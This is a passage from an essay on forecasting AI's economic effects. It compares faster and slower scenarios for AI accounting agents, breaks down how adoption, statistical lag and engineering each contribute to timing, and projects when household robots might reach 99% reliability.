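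A forecaster who treats the four events as one can give any date from 2026 to 2050. Taking the first date as the date of economic change makes the forecast nine years too early in the faster case and 24 years too early in the slower one. An economist could just as easily make the opposite mistake and conclude from the absence of an effect in the 2031 statistics that AI can't do accounts, although in the faster case a dependable product would have been on sale for more than a year.

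The two cases are about 14 years apart on when the economic effect appears. Adoption accounts for nine of those years, the wait for statistics for three, and the disagreement over engineering for only about two. For this job, a forecaster would therefore learn more from watching how fast small companies take up agents than from another benchmark. If AI research sped up enough to halve the recent doubling time, the dependable product would arrive about a year and a half sooner, and the later dates would move up by the same amount unless adoption also got faster.

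For a household robot, engineering accounts for more of the uncertainty. Figure's robots completed 56% of their trials in September 2026, and raising that to 99% would require 1.6 more nines of reliability. At Karpathy's pace of 20 to 30 months per nine, they would reach 99% between mid-2029 and late 2030, close to the earliest date Brooks gave in 2018 for an expensive home robot. But the robots would still do only three chores, and unless the price falls, each would cost $130,000. Brooks's earliest date for an affordable home robot is 2035.
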